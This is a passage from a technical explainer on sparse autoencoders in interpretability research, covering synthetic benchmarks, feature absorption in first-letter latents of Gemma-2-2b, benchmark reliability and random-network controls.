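| SAE | Explained variance, L0 of 25 | MCC, L0 of 25 | F1, L0 of 25 | F1, L0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.818 |
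| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.824 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.578 |

The results vary little between seeds, with standard deviations below 0.005 for every value in the table. The SAE with the best reconstruction has the worst F1, and the Matryoshka SAE recovers the features best despite poor reconstruction. So the toy-model finding that an SAE can reconstruct better by learning the wrong features also holds with thousands of features.

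The benchmark suits Matryoshka SAEs, though. Their smallest prefix had 128 latents, the same as the number of trees. Parents are also at least as frequent as their children and slightly stronger on average, which avoids the case where an early latent represents a strong child instead of its parent. A fairer test would include some weak parents with strong children, and prefixes that don't match the levels of the trees.

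The L0 columns show that BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs detect features better at an L0 of 20, even though the 4,096 most frequent features have a true L0 of about 25. Decode Research attributes this to absorption. Absorption reduces the number of latents an SAE needs to activate, so forcing its L0 up to 25 probably causes some false detections.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. No SAE did well on both, and the best F1 at any L0 was about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the planted firings as labels. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear encoder can therefore detect nearly all of these features, but SAE training doesn't produce that encoder. However, the classifiers were trained with labels for each feature, which SAEs don't have.

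### Changing the correlations and the trees

Correlation made surprisingly little difference. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised its scale from 0 to 0.25 (the default is 0.1), explained variance increased for every SAE except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. They suggest that superposition and hierarchy outweigh the effect of correlation.

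The correlations were also very weak. By hand calculation, the default setting gives two features a typical correlation of about 0.05 in $g$, positive or negative. For features that fire on 5% of inputs, the correlation between their firings is about 0.01. Raising the scale never brings the typical value in $g$ much above 0.08, because above a scale of about 0.13 the procedure shrinks the correlations again to keep them mathematically valid. The five-feature toy model that showed clear mixing at too low an L0 used a correlation of 0.4, so this test provides little evidence about correlations that strong.

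Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran the benchmark with a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The Matryoshka SAE again recovered features best, and Matching Pursuit again reconstructed best. They didn't run the benchmark without a hierarchy, so it's hard to tell how much of the lost F1 comes from hierarchy and how much from superposition or the shortage of latents.

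The spread of the strengths had a clearer effect. Raising their standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 improved MCC for every SAE but lowered F1, because weak firings become hard to tell apart from interference. We would expect the better directions from the four-animal example, since a parent and child whose strengths vary separately no longer look like one feature. L1 SAEs had the best MCC at the high end of this range, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso couldn't explain.

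### How Matching Pursuit overfits

Matching Pursuit SAEs (the MP-SAEs from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which choose latents one at a time) reconstruct well but recover the planted features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. More overlap reduced explained variance for the other SAEs but increased it for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 fell.

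They conclude that the method exploits chance overlaps between directions. A rough hand calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all 4,096 decoder directions are random, so that none represents a planted feature except by accident. At each of 25 steps, the best match removes a small share of what remains:

| Dimensions | Share removed per step | Variance explained after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
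| 256 | 5.5% | About 75% |
| 768 | 1.9% | About 37% |
| 1,536 | 0.9% | About 21% |

In a crowded space, a greedy encoder can therefore reconstruct most of the input without learning any features. This problem would not have shown up on the small synthetic trees where Matching Pursuit had done best.

### Independent features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report much worse recovery, and with no hierarchy at all. Their data differ from SynthSAEBench-16k in several ways that affect the scores:

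| | *Sanity Checks* | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Similarity to nearest neighbour | About 0.36 (calculated by hand) | About 0.15 |
| True L0 | 20 | 34 |
| Rarest features fire | Once in about 316,000 inputs | Once in about 2,000 inputs |
| Correlation and hierarchy | Neither | Both |
| SAE width | 3,200 | 4,096 |

The interference is much stronger in 100 dimensions. If all features had equal strength and an SAE had every direction right, about 35 absent features would still match a typical input better than a typical active one, because of random overlaps. In SynthSAEBench-16k, almost none would. So the *Sanity Checks* data are harder to decode, although their structure is simpler.

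Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE, with the width and L0 set to the true values. In one version, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

In the other version, a few features were common and most were rare, as in language models. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

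The uneven firing rates help explain how an SAE can reach 71% explained variance while recovering only 7–9% of the features. The most frequent 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all firings and roughly the same share of the variance, so an SAE could explain that much by learning only those features. Explained variance weights features by how much they contribute, while the recovery score counts every feature equally, whether it fires once in 20 inputs or once in 300,000.

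The failure in the version with equal firing rates can't be explained that way, so it is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its fixed limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The TopK result shows that the data contain enough information to find the planted directions despite the interference.

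Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, almost the same as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's run, but its recovery score was only 0.32, compared with an MCC of 0.75 in the earlier run. Part of the difference may come from how the scores are averaged. The recovery score, which Conjecture also used, averages over all planted features, whereas MCC averages only over matched pairs. If a 4,096-latent SAE has an MCC of 0.75 and the other 12,288 features match only by chance, the average over all features is about 0.31.

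TopK again recovered the most features, with a score of 0.64. An SAE with 4,096 latents couldn't reach that score if all 16,384 features counted toward it, so the two papers probably used different widths as well, and their recovery scores aren't directly comparable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test an ordinary TopK SAE, and adding one to their table would be useful.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can't calculate MCC for a language model, so they judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to doubt these measures. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b with decoder directions frozen at random values, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. These SAEs scored 0.69 at identifying a concept from a single latent, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs.

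Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench-16k to check such measures against the planted features. The test covered 35 SAEs, from five architectures at seven L0 values each. It also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, built from the true directions and firings of the 4,096 most frequent features. Chanin recreated three common measures from SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs on language models:

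- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier for a concept using only a few latents.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents most important for recognising one class and checks whether the classifiers for related classes still work.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted concept are off.

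A good measure should rank the SAEs in much the same order as MCC or F1. These are the rank correlations with MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a reversed order. The tasks involve planted features that the SAEs are wide enough to represent:

| Measure | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1, 4 or 16 latents | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP, 10, 100 or 500 latents | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
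| SCR, 10, 100 or 500 latents | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. As a control, Chanin repeated it on single features too rare to be among the 4,096, and its correlation with MCC stayed between 0.01 and 0.23, as it should. TPP failed the same control, since its scores agreed more closely with MCC on features that the SAEs had no latents for. SCR failed more obviously. Even with 10 latents, where its correlation looks fairly high, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the synthetic data.

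The exact correlations deserve some caution, because the 35 SAEs come from only five architectures and any measure that happens to order those five correctly will show a high correlation. The perfect SAE is a more convincing test, because a sound measure should never rank it below a flawed one.

Even sparse probing can miss feature splitting. Probes using 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen latents are often enough to detect a parent feature that has split. If "animal" has split into four latents, a classifier can add them up and detect animals perfectly. High accuracy with several latents therefore doesn't show that any one latent represents the parent.

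### A hierarchy made only of firing rules

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the imperfect scores expose a problem with SAEs and their training. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction, so the scores can't be explained by concepts not being simple directions, which critics often suggest is why SAEs fail on language models. The argument is sound but limited, because parent features that rarely fire alone and a shortage of latents would make recovery difficult for any method that uses only the activations.

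In this benchmark, parent and child features are related only by when and how strongly they fire. Their directions are random, so poodle and husky are no more similar than two unrelated features, except for the parents they share. In a language model, the directions for related concepts might themselves be similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy to plant.

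Decode Research points out that if an SAE can't recover sparse linear features under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on a real model. A high score is much weaker evidence that an SAE can be trusted. No later layer reads the synthetic activations, so the benchmark can't test whether an SAE correctly shows whether a model uses "animal" as a unit.

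## First-letter features in Gemma 2: a real split checked against labels

With a planted hierarchy, the experimenter knows when a parent feature should fire. Spelling gives us nearly the same knowledge for a real language model. Gemma-2-2b receives text as tokens, many of them whole words, so it has to learn how each one is spelled. The experimenter can see each token's first letter, and can therefore count how often a "starts with S" latent fails to fire on a token that starts with S. Spelling also provides a strict hierarchy, because the word "short" always starts with S, just as a dog is always an animal.

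Chanin and colleagues used this to look for absorption outside their toy models. Their prompts give the first letters of a few words and end with a new word for the model to complete, as in "dog has the first letter:". Gemma-2-2b does this well for tokens of any length, so its activations must contain the answer. For each letter, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the activations at the new word, and kept 20% of the tokens for testing. They ran the same activations through SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

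One latent, or at most a couple, usually stood out, but no SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. At high L0, they missed fewer but fired on more wrong ones, the same trade-off as in SynthSAEBench. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, though the best L0 varied by letter.

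An SAE could have a nearly complete "starts with S" latent, but training doesn't produce one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if one flat boundary can. The probes are flat boundaries too, and they classify first letters well, so the simple form of the encoder doesn't explain the misses.

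### Upper-case and lower-case L

Some of the misses have a harmless explanation. In a layer 0 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents matched the probe for L. One fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each therefore misses about half of the concept, and a person who looks at examples of both can see why.

Chanin and colleagues detect such splits with a *k-sparse probe*, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which leaves most weights near zero, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They then train a new probe on those latents alone, and repeat this as they increase $k$ by one each time. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as another piece of a split. For L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about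 0.08, and each later latent added less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent made much difference. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have worked about as well.

These splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0, as the toy models would suggest.

It is harder to tell whether a feature really split. Every L is either uppercase or lowercase, so a parent feature for L would never fire without one of its two children. The four-animal example has the same problem, since its activations are the same with or without a planted parent. Chanin himself later noted that a model might represent "is letter L" as "is capital L or is lowercase L". If so, the SAE has recovered two real features, and the label "is letter L" has no single matching feature in the model.

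### The latent that misses "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have added if it had fired.

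To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues *ablated* each active latent (set its activation to zero). They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that nothing else changed. Then they measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by much less than 0.5.

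Latent 1085 probably also carries information about what "short" means, which could have caused the effect. To test this, they removed the probe direction from its decoder and ablated the latent again. The effect disappeared, so it had come from the small S component.

This is the same absorption as in the toy models, but the parent feature makes up a smaller share of the absorbing latent. The dog latent in the four-feature experiment had a similarity of 0.71 to "animal", whereas latent 1085 has a similarity of only 0.12 to the S direction, so it adds about eight units of other content for every unit of S. By hand calculation, an L1 penalty would still favour absorption. The penalty would be 9.3 with separate latents for one unit of S and 8.3 units of "short", but 8.3 with a single latent, so absorption avoids nearly all of the penalty for representing the parent separately. The L0 penalty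 in JumpReLU SAEs favours absorption whatever the proportions.

Because the similarity is low, a researcher who matched latents by decoder direction, with a cutoff such as 0.7, would see no relation between latent 1085 and the letter S.

### The absorption rate

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate*. For each letter, they proceed as follows:

1. Use the k-sparse probe to find the letter's main latents. There is one if the letter hasn't split, and several if it has.
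2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
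5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

For example, suppose the probe recognised 1,000 S-tokens and the main latents missed 150 of them. If 60 of those 150 met the conditions in step 4, the rate would be 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

The researchers chose both thresholds by inspecting cases. The similarity threshold mainly screens out latents unrelated to spelling, since most absorbing latents had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. The researchers expect that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would give similar results.

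The absorption rate increased with width and with sparsity. It had no clear pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also trained L1 SAEs on Llama-3.2-1b and Qwen2 0.5B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. All of these SAEs showed absorption.

Width probably has this effect because every S-word is a possible child. An SAE with 16,000 latents has too few to represent each token separately, so the general latent still covers many words. A wider SAE has room for latents for more individual words, and each of these can absorb the letter.

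Chanin and colleagues call the rate a conservative estimate. It leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent still fires weakly, as happened in the toy model where the parent's strength varied.

The first step also hides some absorption. Suppose the main latent makes no false detections and finds 80% of a letter's tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Adding a latent that finds another 5% raises F1 by 0.03, so the k-sparse test counts it as part of a split. The same would happen in the main animal-and-dog experiment, where the animal latent also has an F1 of 0.89 and adding the dog latent raises it to 1. The test would count both as main latents, so there would be no missed animals left to count, and the measured absorption rate would be zero for an SAE with full absorption. The method therefore classifies large pieces as splits and small ones as absorption,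 even if the same mechanism produced both.

The absorption rate is also measured only up to layer 17. Around layer 18, the model's attention moves information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. After that, ablating latents at the word has little effect. Absorption probably continues in later layers, but this method can't detect it.

### Later measurements

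Chanin and colleagues suggested a way around the layer limit, which is to drop the ablation and ask how much of the probe direction each latent supplies. If $p$ is the probe direction, latent $i$'s share is

$$\frac{f_i \,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p} .$$

A researcher can add up the shares of several latents and let the main latent fire weakly as long as its own share stays small. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure along these lines in *SAEBench* after manual checks found absorption that the original rate had missed. Their version works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the component.

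They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-160m. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores, which agrees with the results of Bussmann and colleagues. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also concludes from SAEBench results that a low L0 goes with high absorption. So the main trends have held up under a second definition, though mostly on the same model and the same spelling task.

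Two more recent works go beyond that setting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs the first-letter test on GPT-2 SAEs and extends it to families of concepts, which is useful because spelling is an unusual kind of feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs all use a Matryoshka loss, which should reduce absorption, but the absorption rate still needs to be measured.

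Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one fault rather than scoring general quality. Checking the measure against SynthSAEBench, where every parent feature is known, would show how much absorption it misses.

### How well the toy models predicted the results

Most of what the toy models predict about absorption has a counterpart in the first-letter results:

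| Prediction from planted features | First-letter result |
|---|---|
| The parent's latent goes silent and the child's latent writes the parent's direction | Confirmed for "short" by ablation |
| Absorption doesn't need an L1 penalty | Present in L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs |
| Stronger sparsity increases it | The rate rises as L0 falls |
| Extra latents don't cure it | The rate rises with width |
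| Matryoshka training reduces it | Matryoshka SAEs score best |
| The parent's encoder contains a negative child component | Proposed as a way to detect absorption, but not tested |

The last row would be the most specific test. Several mechanisms could make a general latent miss some words, but a negative "short" component in the encoder of latent 6510, with none in its decoder, would be hard to explain without absorption.

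The study can't establish that "starts with S" is one of the model's own features. Chanin and colleagues chose the concept, labelled the tokens and trained the probe, so the parent feature came from them, not from the model. A probe will find a direction for any property that a flat boundary can separate, whether or not the model represents that property as a single feature.

The evidence also fits another explanation, in which the model may store each word's spelling as part of that word's own representation. S-words would share a component because later layers have to turn all of them into the same answer, and the "short" latent would correctly include that component. Latent 6510 would represent the S-words that have no latent of their own, much like the "unspecified animal" feature, so it would be correct for it not to activate on "short".

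Still, the ablations show that later layers of a real network use the shared direction when the model names a first letter, which no toy model could show. In an editing experiment that supports this, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a random new one. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer substantially. These are average results, and the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

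However, all these prompts are about spelling, so they don't show whether the model uses the same direction when it processes ordinary text, or whether it needs a single feature for S at all.

### Evidence for real families

The best evidence that families of latents reflect the model's own structure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested their L0 theory on Pythia-160m. They took families from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction than they matched those of its individual members. Their theory predicts how this gap varies between families.

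The families followed the predicted order, which corresponds to a negative rank correlation. On families that the researchers hadn't used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Groups with members swapped in from other families didn't reproduce either result in 500 random draws. An SAE's decoder directions therefore contain some information about real semantic families, which we wouldn't predict from the training objective alone.

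The result is less secure than those correlations suggest. Zhang and colleagues chose a different measure for each layer after seeing the first set of families, and the layer 6 measure did no better than random groups at layer 11. The effect was absent at layer 3. The random groups also didn't match the real ones in word frequency or in how similar the words were, so either difference could contribute to the result.

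Their interventions don't single out a parent latent either. Adding a family's direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's score for the category's name, and subtracting it lowered the score. But adding the direction of one member had the same typical effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the family's directions as a group, not from a particular parent latent. This supports a link between related latents but doesn't show that a general feature has split into them.

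Zhang, Lin and colleagues offer a more philosophical defence. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so any set a latent fires on is a concept, even if people have no word for it. On this view, "starts with S, except for *short*" is a mistake only by human standards. This is fair as a description of the SAE, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs a detector for S, and it isn't evidence that the language model uses that set.

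### Latents from a network that has learned nothing

Interpretable latents can appear without any learned structure behind them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used several kinds of copy:

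- the model as it was before training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back;
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

To score a latent, a language model wrote an explanation of what activates it, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in new text. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. The noise control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

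The latents themselves differed, though. In the random networks, each latent tended to fire on one token or a handful, while in the trained network, latents fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as they would if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse before a network processes it, since most words are rare, and that random weights preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

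A random network could also produce a latent for "short", so finding one is little evidence of what the model has learned. A "starts with S" latent is better evidence, because S-words share no direction if every token has an unrelated random vector. In that case, a "short" latent would also have no parent to absorb. S-words could still share a direction in the copies with trained embeddings, because those embeddings may already contain spelling. Running the first-letter test on both kinds of copy would show how much of the split at layer 0 comes from the embeddings alone.

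The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2b are the reverse control. They detected concepts almost as well as ordinary SAEs and scored about the same on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A family of readable latents is therefore weak evidence that SAE training has found the right directions, even in a model with many features to find.

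### Checking a reported split

A reader who meets a claim that one feature has split into several can ask for these checks:

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Count each latent's misses on labelled examples, not only its strongest activations | That a latent represents the whole concept its name suggests |
| Add latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time | That one latent already does the job and the others are redundant |
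| Compare the general latent's encoder and decoder | Hedging, if the decoder contains none of the specific feature |
| Ablate a specific latent with and without the shared direction | That the latent's other content explains its effect on the model |
| Repeat the training with other seeds, widths and L0 values | That the split is an accident of one run |
| Swap in unrelated latents to make false families of the same size | That any group of latents would look equally related |
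| Train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights | That the split requires anything the model learned, if it appears there too |
| Train the same SAE on planted features with matching firing rates but no parent | That the split is evidence of a parent, if it appears there too |

Running the checks in this order can save compute, because counting misses needs only labels and a single pass through the SAE, while the last two checks require new training runs. For most concepts, the labels are the harder requirement. First letters are easy to label, but nobody has a complete list of the tokens on which "deception" should be active.

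No check in the table can show that the model has a parent feature. The fourth comes closest because it shows that later layers use the shared direction, but only for the task in the prompt. The published evidence for the L split consists of the latents' similarity to the probe, examples of what activates each latent, and the jump in F1 from one latent to two. This evidence is enough to conclude that the SAE separates capital from lower-case L, but not that Gemma-2-2b has a single feature for both.
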